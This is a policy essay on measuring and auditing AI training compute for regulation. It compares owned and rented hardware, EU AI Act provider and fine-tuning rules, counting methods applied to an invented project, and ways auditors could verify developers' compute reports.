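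R1-Zero is a cleaner example because its scores come from the start and end of the same training run. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Competition problems suit reinforcement learning particularly well because a program can check the answers, so the gain may be smaller for writing or general knowledge. The gain also depended on pre-training, so a small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a strong base model without removing the need for one.

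Compute totals give every FLOP the same weight, which is a serious problem if they are supposed to track capability. Suppose one developer uses 10^25 FLOP entirely for pre-training, and another uses 9 × 10^24 for pre-training and 10^24 for reasoning training. Their totals are identical, but the second model would probably be much better at mathematics. Including the compute for teacher models, generated data and failed experiments would not fix this, because the wider total would still weight every FLOP equally.

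A narrow compute total can fall even as models improve, and GPT-5 may be an example. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch attributes this to reasoning methods, which allow roughly ten times less pre-training for the same performance. As a rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate that varies between tests, and OpenAI has not published the compute for either model.

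OpenAI's research and development compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Its best model's capability also rose, while the compute used for the final training run probably fell. Models can't be ranked by a company-wide total, so this spending is better evidence of the company's overall effort than of any one model's capability.

Regulators could try to give reinforcement learning more weight per FLOP, but the right weight would change with the amount of training. Pre-training provides a target at every token. If an agent works for a million tokens and then passes or fails a test, the result provides at most one bit of information. Longer tasks may therefore make each FLOP of reinforcement learning less productive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers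 typically need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model answers. He attributes the impressive early gains to developers starting with very little reinforcement learning, so they could still make such large increases.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on this are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and its successor o3. It adds that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks it could not do before, however long it reasoned. A weight based on o1 would be too high for a model with far more reinforcement learning if Ord is right, but it could be too low if the methods have improved as Epoch AI expects.

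## Who reports compute that is rented, bought or supplied by others

A compute total also depends on whose machines and whose work it covers. AI developers often train models on other companies' chips, and some buy data that suppliers produced by running models.

Renting chips is different from buying work, even though both arrive as invoices. A developer that rents a cluster decides which jobs run on it, whereas one that buys a dataset receives only the result. Imagine a developer that performs 2 × 10^25 FLOP of research in a year on its own chips and 7 × 10^25 on rented ones. It leases some of its other chips to another company, which performs 3 × 10^25 FLOP of research on them. It also buys generated data that took the supplier 10^25 FLOP to make. In units of 10^25 FLOP, its total could be any of these:

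Hardware it owns: 2 + 3 = 5

Hardware it uses: 2 + 7 = 9

Hardware it uses, plus work it buys: 2 + 7 + 1 = 10

The total for owned hardware is the smallest, and more than half of it is another company's research.

### Owned and used compute at real companies

Counting only the compute OpenAI owns would miss almost all of what it uses. At the end of 2024, it rented data centres with a capacity of 0.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of capacity based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI and Anthropic still owned very little of their hardware in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

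Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had gone on chips, it would be only about a twentieth of the $8.9 billion Anthropic recorded for compute and infrastructure. The company had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, so adding up its contracts would count a great deal of computation that nobody has performed.

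UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that partners will supply the property, power and day-to-day operations for Anthropic's planned data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its "own" data centres, which is misleading given this arrangement.

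Counting the chips that Google and Meta own overstates how much compute their AI laboratories use. Google owned the equivalent of roughly 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million (range 1 million to 2.5 million). The rest served Google's cloud customers and other products. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and its laboratory used perhaps 1 million.

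The fees a company pays for compute may not cover all the compute it uses. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research, so its fees should cover all the hardware it uses, but Z.ai's fees leave out the research hardware it owns. If that hardware accounted for a tenth of Z.ai's true research compute cost, the total would be $240 million instead of $216 million.

In 2026, SpaceX began renting capacity to Anthropic and agreed to rent some to Google, both of which compete with its own AI division. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, including about 300,000 at the original site. Anthropic has since rented all of the original site. If nothing else had changed, counting by owner would assign all 550,000 to SpaceX, while counting by user would assign 300,000 to Anthropic and 250,000 to SpaceX.

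SpaceX was also expanding Colossus II and renting part of it to Anthropic. The SpaceX filing that Willison quotes listed Anthropic's payments as $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's own filing showed about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A tally of 2026 compute by user therefore has to track the chips month by month, and the payments alone do not show how many chip-hours Anthropic received.

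Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reports that Google has contracted to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. A user-based tally would assign these chips to Google. If Google rented them to its cloud customers, the tally would have to assign them to those customers instead.

| Hardware | By owner | By user | Do the user's fees to others show it? |
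|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres OpenAI rented in 2024 | Cloud companies | OpenAI | Yes |
| Cloud chips MiniMax uses for research | Cloud companies | MiniMax | Yes |
| Research hardware Z.ai owns | Z.ai | Z.ai | No |
| The original Colossus site since its rental | SpaceX | Anthropic | Yes |
| Chips SpaceX rents to Google | SpaceX | Google, or its customers | Yes |

It can also be unclear who the user is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Epoch AI estimates that including this compute might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. This compute serves customers, so it doesn't belong in a research total, but it would affect estimates of research compute as a share of everything OpenAI uses.

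### Control, ownership and supply chains in carbon accounting

Companies that report greenhouse-gas emissions have a similar problem, because they lease buildings, share factories and buy from suppliers. Many follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development.

Under the Protocol's Corporate Standard of 2004, a company counts emissions by either ownership or control. Under the ownership method, it counts each operation's emissions in proportion to its stake. Under the control method, it counts all emissions from the operations it controls and none from the others. For example, one company might own 60% of a power station that emits a million tonnes a year, while another owns 40% and runs it. By ownership, they report 600,000 and 400,000 tonnes. By operational control, the company that runs the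 station reports the full million. The Standard also allows a test of financial control, which would probably assign the million tonnes to the majority owner. If both companies use the same method, they count every tonne once between them.

The company then sorts its emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources inside its boundary, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain, including the production of goods and services it buys, and from the use of its products. Emissions in one company's scope 3 also fall in another's scope 1 or 2, and adding up every company's scope 3 would count many of the same tonnes repeatedly. The Corporate Standard makes reporting scope 3 optional, but a companion standard from 2011 requires it.

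For development effort, the relevant kind of control is over the workload, meaning who decides what the chips calculate. Under the operational control approach to emissions reporting, a cloud company would normally report the electricity used by the buildings and machines it runs under scope 2, and its customers would report it under scope 3. Applied to compute, the same test would assign most of OpenAI's research compute to its cloud providers.

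A comparable split for compute would have separate lines for a developer's own work and for its suppliers' work. The imagined developer would report:

| Line | Amount | Who else would report the same operations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own work on chips it owns | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Nobody |
| Its own work on chips it rents | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | The chips' owner, as work by a tenant |
| Suppliers' work behind what it bought | 10^25 FLOP | The supplier, as its own work |
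| Tenants' work on chips it rents out, listed but not added | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The tenant, as its own work |

If every company reported this way, an industry total of each company's own work on owned and rented chips would count each operation once. The supplier line would have to be left out of that total, but it would show how much a developer relied on others. It should be compulsory, unlike scope 3 in the Corporate Standard, because otherwise readers could not tell a developer that bought nothing from one that left the line out. If a supplier won't disclose its compute, the developer could enter "unknown" and the price it paid.

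A chip owner would usually know how many hours its tenants rented, but not how much of the chips' capacity they used. It could therefore report chip-hours and let the tenants report the FLOP.

### Who must report in the EU

The EU places its duties on a model's provider, whoever owns the chips. A provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If company A pays company B to develop a model and then releases it, the European Commission treats A as the provider. A therefore needs compute records from B, which may have done all the computing on machines it owns or rents. A developer that uploads a model to another company's online repository also remains the provider.

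Providers outside the EU have the same duties and must appoint a representative inside it. A developer can state clearly that others may not distribute or use its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company may then have to estimate the compute of a model it had no part in training.

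The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under an indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would be hard to apply fairly to models of different sizes.

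A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original counts as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, the limit is 3 × 10^24 if the modifier knows that figure and 90 times lower if it cannot estimate it. The original developer can therefore disclose its compute to spare some customers duties that they would take on only because they could not estimate the figure.

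When the Commission wrote the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to pass the test. Cursor's Composer 2.5 now appears to pass it. A modification uses more than a third of the original's compute if it accounts for more than a quarter of the combined total, and Cursor puts its own share at 85%. That share may include some compute the Commission would exclude, but it is far above a quarter. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it would probably be the provider of the modified version, while Moonshot AI would remain responsible for the original.

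Under the ordinary rules for general-purpose models, a modifier's duties cover only the modification. For example, it must document what it changed and which data it added, but does not have to describe the original training again. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modified model is also treated as posing systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

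The guidelines are less clear about a modification that takes a model over the threshold. Say the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 4 × 10^24, for a combined total of 1.2 × 10^25. The modifier passes the one-third test. The passage on modifiers covers only originals that already pose systemic risk, but the annex requires developers who build on existing weights to include the compute used to train them, so the modifier probably has to report the combined total.

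It can also be unclear who made a modification. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The customer supplies the data and pays, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor would often favor treating the original developer as the modifier, even though the customer chose what the model learned.

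### Separate reports for models and clusters

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 required separate reports about models and computing clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report their training runs to the federal government, with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

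The interim threshold for a cluster was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast connections between machines. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 100,000 chips. With 40% utilisation, such a cluster could have reached the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days.

Under this arrangement, a developer that trained on a rented cluster would have reported the run, and the cluster's owner would have reported the hardware. The reports would not have double-counted compute, because the developer's covered the number of operations performed and the owner's covered how fast the machines could perform them. It was less clear whether a company with a long lease also "possessed" the cluster and had to report it.

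### Partners and contractors

When several companies develop a model together, someone has to report the compute for the whole project. Suppose two formal partners each put 6 × 10^24 FLOP into training one model. Casper and colleagues treat them as one developer, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and neither partner can report only its half as the model's compute. The EU also counts both halves, because its threshold applies to the model. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

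A partnership in this sense has to involve developing a model together. SpaceX supplies Anthropic with chips under a contract worth billions of dollars, but it would make no sense to combine their research as if they were one developer. Casper and colleagues limit the idea to entities that formally collaborate on a model, which seems to exclude a company that only supplies compute. They leave crowdsourced projects, and federated projects in which participants train on their own machines, to be addressed in more detailed standards.

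Treating partners as one gives a total for the joint model, but not for each partner's research over a year. To give a yearly figure, each partner could report the operations it directed, or the partners could split the total in proportion to their stakes in the project, much as the power station's owners do.

Contractors usually work for a developer without being its partner. The EU's rule on private generated data also covers data that a provider buys, although the provider may have to estimate the compute behind it. Casper and colleagues also count purchases, queries to other companies' systems and outsourced development. If a queried model serves as a teacher, there is also the question of whether to count its training compute.

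Training environments are a different kind of purchase. An environment for reinforcement learning might be a copy of an office program with a set of tasks and a way to score them, and the contractor may run an existing model on the tasks to check that they are solvable but not too easy. Suppose it builds 1,000 tasks and has a model with 100 billion active parameters try each one 100 times, at 50,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts take

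2 × 10^11 × 1,000 × 100 × 50,000 = 10^21 FLOP,

which is a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The Commission has no specific rule for environments. Its general rule would seem to include these attempts if the contractor used them to choose or repair the tasks, but leaving them out would rarely change a total by much. The far larger computation comes when the developer trains its model in the environment, and those rollouts are the developer's own work.

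Environments can still be expensive because people have to design and check them, so they matter more for a cost threshold than for a compute threshold. Casper and colleagues propose counting purchases, but not human labour, as part of development. Under a literal reading of their proposal, a developer that pays a contractor $10 million to build environments by hand would count the $10 million, while one that pays its own staff the same amount for the same work would count nothing.

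Hardware raises the same difficulty, since Casper and colleagues also leave out the cost of procuring it. A developer that rents its chips can report its rental fees, but one that bought them would need to assign a price to each chip-hour. DeepSeek did this by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Z.ai could price its own hardware in the same way and add that cost to its research total.

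## One project counted under each rule, and what an auditor could check

To make the counting rules easier to compare, this section applies each one to the same invented project. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 units.

A developer uses 6 units of compute on pre-training a model and 2 on reinforcement learning, including the rollouts. An earlier model uses 3 units to generate private training data, and the developer keeps a tenth of that data. A finished teacher model, which took 20 units to train, uses 1 unit to produce soft labels. Reward models take 0.3 units to train. The developer also abandons a full-scale run after 4 units and uses 30 on smaller experiments. It does all this work itself, and for simplicity, evaluation takes no compute.

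| Activity | Pre-training only | Final training run | Joint Research Centre study's test | EU rule | Whole effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Private synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Teacher's outputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reward models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Abandoned full-scale run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
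| Smaller experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | **6** | **8** | **9** | **12** | **66.3** |

The widest total is 11 times the narrowest, and the final training run is about 12% of the whole effort. The project exceeds 10^25 FLOP only under the EU rule and the whole-effort count. No total reaches the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws, although the whole effort comes to two-thirds of it.

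The discarded samples alone take the project over the EU's threshold. If only the samples that the developer kept counted, generating data would add 0.3 units instead of 3, and the total would be

8 + 0.3 + 1 = 9.3.

Most of these totals also depend on how a reader resolves something that the rule's text leaves open.

| Rule | Total | Reading that would change it | Total on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
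| Final training run | 8 | Rollouts do not count (supposing that they took 1.5 of the 2 units) | 6.5 |
| Joint Research Centre study's test | 9 | Another student could use the soft labels, so they are a general resource | 8 |
| EU rule | 12 | The discarded samples were a failed experiment | 9.3 |
| EU rule | 12 | The abandoned run counts because the developer intended it to improve the model | 16 |
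| EU rule | 12 | AI agents ran all the smaller experiments and applied the results, so the lessons were not "learnt by humans" | 42 |
| Whole effort | 66.3 | Only work upstream of the released model counts | 32.3 |

The EU rule does not clearly cover the abandoned run. The European Commission excludes research that helps only through what people learn from it, but its examples do not include a full-scale run that failed. Leaving the run out seems the better reading, because nothing from it reached the released model. If the developer had started the final run from a copy of the model saved 3 units into the abandoned run, the rule on reused weights would add those 3 units, for a total of 15.

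### When measurement error changes the answer

These totals assume that the developer measured everything exactly. With the European Commission's 30% margin of error, the true total behind a report of 12 units could be anywhere from 8.4 to 15.6, which could put it above or below the threshold.

With the same margin, the final training run could be anywhere from 5.6 to 10.4 units and the study's count from 6.3 to 11.7, so both ranges also straddle the threshold. The pre-training figure would stay below it, at 4.2 to 7.8, and the whole effort far above it, at 46.4 to 86.2. More careful measurement could show which side of the threshold the three middle totals fall on. It wouldn't move the other two across the threshold, because they are on opposite sides due to what they include.

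The margin is a share of the reported figure rather than the true one, so a provider that reported 9.5 units would be within it even if the true total were 12.35. Two providers with identical projects could therefore report 9.5 and 12 in good faith, and only the second would notify the Commission. The guidelines still require a provider's "best judgement", so it cannot report 9.5 if its best estimate is 12. It must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. An auditor could use that record to check whether the assumptions all lower the total.

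A large error in estimating one activity can have little effect on the total. Suppose the developer had bought the synthetic data and guessed that the supplier kept one sample in ten. If the supplier kept one in five, generation took 1.5 units and the EU total is 10.5. If it kept one in twenty, generation took 6 units and the total is 15. Both totals are within 30% of the estimated 12, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of two is good enough here. But if the supplier kept only one in a hundred, generation took 30 units and the total is 39.

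### Two estimates instead of one

Erben and colleagues would require providers to report two estimates, one from chip records and one from the parameter formula. The two methods differ by 1.4 times on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs of estimates are much further apart. The regulator would compare the threshold with the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is

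√1.4 ≈ 1.18

times the lower one, so it differs from each by a factor of less than 1.2.

The study's main text specifies the geometric mean, but its annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.5 and 11.9 units, the geometric mean is 10.06 and the harmonic mean is 9.92, so the choice of mean would determine whether this model exceeded the threshold. Few models will be that close, but a regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose one formula.

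A more serious problem is that the two estimates may not cover the same work. Averaging makes sense when both describe the same jobs and differ by chance. But suppose the chip records include the abandoned run and the parameter formula does not, so the estimates are 12 and 8. Their geometric mean, 9.8, doesn't match the total under any of the rules. The ratio between them is 1.5, close to the ordinary disagreement between the methods, so an auditor could easily mistake an abandoned run for noise. An auditor would do better to find out why the estimates differ before averaging them.

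Erben and colleagues suggest treating a large difference between the two methods as a warning, and their example of an implausible gap is more than ten times. Chip records for the entire invented project would pass that test, since 66.3 is about eight times 8. A much lower limit seems reasonable, because Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two.

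The 20% exemption for minor activities that Erben and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. They chose 20% by rounding up the disagreement that remains after averaging, reasoning that anything smaller is within the measurement error. In the invented project, the teacher's outputs account for 11% of the total under their test, so the developer could apparently certify them as minor and report 8 units instead of 9.

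An omission always lowers the total, unlike a measurement error, which can also raise it. A developer with a full count of 12 units could leave out activities worth 2.3 and report 9.7. Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds operate on a scale of factors of ten, so modest errors matter little. That is true of most models, but not of those near a threshold. They would also let the regulator ask developers to count particular techniques, but the regulator could ask only about techniques it already knew of.

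The Commission adopted neither proposal in its guidelines. A provider may use a single method, and there is no general exemption for minor activities.

### Reports, job records and invoices

A developer could give an auditor three main kinds of record, each of which would establish something different.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised report | Which activities the developer counted, how it calculated each amount, and why it left others out | Whether the list is complete and the amounts are correct |
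| Job records | Which chips ran, for how long, and which saved model each job started from | Why the developer ran the job and what anyone learned from it |
| Invoices | How many chip-hours, tokens or datasets the developer bought, and at what price | What it ran on the rented chips, and how much compute a supplier used |

Casper and colleagues give the most detailed outline of an itemised report. For each data preparation, training or testing activity, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, show the calculation, and state the cost and compute. It would also explain any estimates, any reliance on open resources, and any claim that the work served only to reduce risks to society. Casper and colleagues compare the estimates to the "fair value" that accountants assign to assets without a clear market price, and suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods and margins of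 error.

The report for the invented project would have eight lines, and a reader could calculate all five totals from them, but an auditor would need other records to check the lines. Suppose the developer rented Nvidia H100 chips for everything, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. The final training run would have taken about 5.6 million chip-hours and cost $11 million, while the whole project would have taken 47 million and cost $93 million. An auditor who saw invoices for $93 million could tell that the final run was a small part of the work, but not whether the rest went to a teacher, to experiments or to another model.

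In the EU, some of this information should already exist. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act requires providers to document training compute, training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and that the regulator could use the energy figure as a further check on the compute figure. Comparing the two can expose an arithmetical mistake or a careless false report, but if a developer leaves its experiments out of both figures, they will still agree.

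The Commission can also demand information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. A written answer is the provider's own account, so the Commission would need underlying records to verify it.

### Tracing a job to the released model

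An auditor checking a narrow count needs proof of which jobs belonged to the final run. Job records can provide this if each one identifies the saved copy of the model that the job started from and the copy it produced. The auditor can then trace the copies back from the released model to its random starting parameters. In the invented project, the jobs on that path would add up to 8 units, and the abandoned run would be a side branch that doesn't lead to the released model.

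The developer could have edited the records, so the auditor might repeat a few short stretches of training from a saved copy and the recorded data, and check whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. If the developer left out a job that changed the model, two saved copies would have no recorded job between them, and the auditor could find that gap without knowing what else the developer's chips were doing. But the auditor would need access to the model's parameters and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

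*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building this kind of tracing into the hardware. A secure processor would track how much computation went into each intermediate result and attach a verifiable "receipt" when passing the result on. Adding up the receipts from the random starting point to the final parameters would give the model's training compute. The receipts could also contain hashes, short codes calculated from the training data, so the developer could later prove which data it had used. To avoid counting the same computation twice, the system would need to track where it came from in some detail.

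Receipts would work better for a narrow count than for the EU rule. They would leave out an abandoned run, because no receipt would connect it to the final parameters. But they would also leave out the nine-tenths of the synthetic data that the developer discarded, which the EU counts. If the receipts stayed attached to the soft labels, the auditor could also trace them to the 20 units used to train the teacher, which the EU leaves out. The auditor would therefore need a rule for where to stop tracing, as well as separate records of discarded data. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for comprehensive hardware monitoring did not yet exist.

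### Checking the work behind training data

To check a count under the EU rule, an auditor would need to trace the released model and examine records of the jobs that generated its synthetic training data. Those records would have to show the generating model's size and how many tokens it wrote. The synthetic dataset contains only the samples the developer kept, which account for 0.3 of the 3 units. If the developer deleted the rejected samples and kept no generation records, the auditor could not find the other 2.7 units by inspecting the dataset.

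The exclusion for human lessons is even harder to audit, because job records do not show whether a person or a program used the results of an experiment. The auditor would have to rely on the purpose stated in the itemised report, perhaps supported by interviews or internal messages. Chip records also cannot separate two processes that share a chip, as Erben and colleagues explain, so a developer might have to run counted and uncounted work on different machines. For this reason, the study recommends that regulators avoid excluding particular techniques, although its own test excludes some.

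A developer that buys its data may have no records of the jobs that generated it. An auditor could use an invoice to check the purchase against a cost threshold, but not to determine whether to add 3 units or 30 to a FLOP count.

Erben and colleagues also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This requires no access to the developer's machines and might detect an undeclared run. But the invented model learned from a teacher that took 20 units to train, so it could perform much better than other models with a total of 8 or 12 units, even though its developer followed the rule exactly. An unusual score would be a good reason to ask about teachers and generated data, but weak evidence of a false report.

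### Comparing the whole effort with total chip use

An auditor can check a whole-effort count by estimating all the compute the chips used, then determining how much of it the developer's declared activities explain, ideally all of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. So the auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's own logs, the study considers combining sensors outside the chips with methods such as re-running part of the declared work.

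Suppose the invented developer works on no other models, and an auditor estimates from chip records that it used 150 units in the period. The developer declares 66.3 units for the project and 70 for serving customers, which together account for 91% of the estimate. The remaining 13.7 units would be enough to train another model above the EU's threshold, but they may not exist. If the auditor assumed 40% utilisation and the chips achieved only 36%, the true total was 135 units and nothing is missing. The comparison is therefore much better for confirming the rough size of the whole effort than for ruling out one undeclared model.

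An auditor could handle this uncertainty by assuming that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently. At 50% utilisation, a final run of 8 units would need about 4.5 million H100-hours. If the chips were active for 5.6 million hours, the developer would have to explain the other 1.1 million. The explanation might be that utilisation was 40%. Assuming high efficiency makes the auditor less likely to miss hidden work, but it also means an inefficient developer has to explain more hours.

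Chips may repeat calculations to save memory, which creates another gap between reported compute and chip records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, the chips would perform 12 units of compute for the hypothetical 8-unit final run. The extra 4 units would equal the abandoned run, and the total would match the EU figure, only by coincidence. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude repeated calculations, so a developer would need to list those calculations separately for an auditor to reconcile its report with the chip records.

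The auditor also has to separate research from serving customers, and billing records could help. If the model that customers use has 100 billion active parameters, 70 units could process about 350 trillion tokens. If the bills covered only 250 trillion, paid service would explain 50 units, and the developer would have to account for the other 20. Those 20 might have gone to free use, or to synthetic data that the developer generated on the same machines and recorded as customer service.

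Cloud providers could supply some of the evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they total the FLOP each customer used across its jobs and check the result against the chip-hours they billed. They would report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the U.S. agency that administers export controls, or to accredited auditors. Comparing the totals with bills could reveal jobs missing from the logs, because the customer would have been billed for those hours. A customer could still divide its work among several clouds, so the providers would probably need to share information.

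Erben and colleagues observe that this evidence is less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. They also note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or new powers abroad. As an alternative, they suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud provider for usage data and submit it as proof. For the invented developer, that data could support a total of roughly 136 units for research and customer service together, but the Commission would still need job records to identify the 12 that count under its rule.
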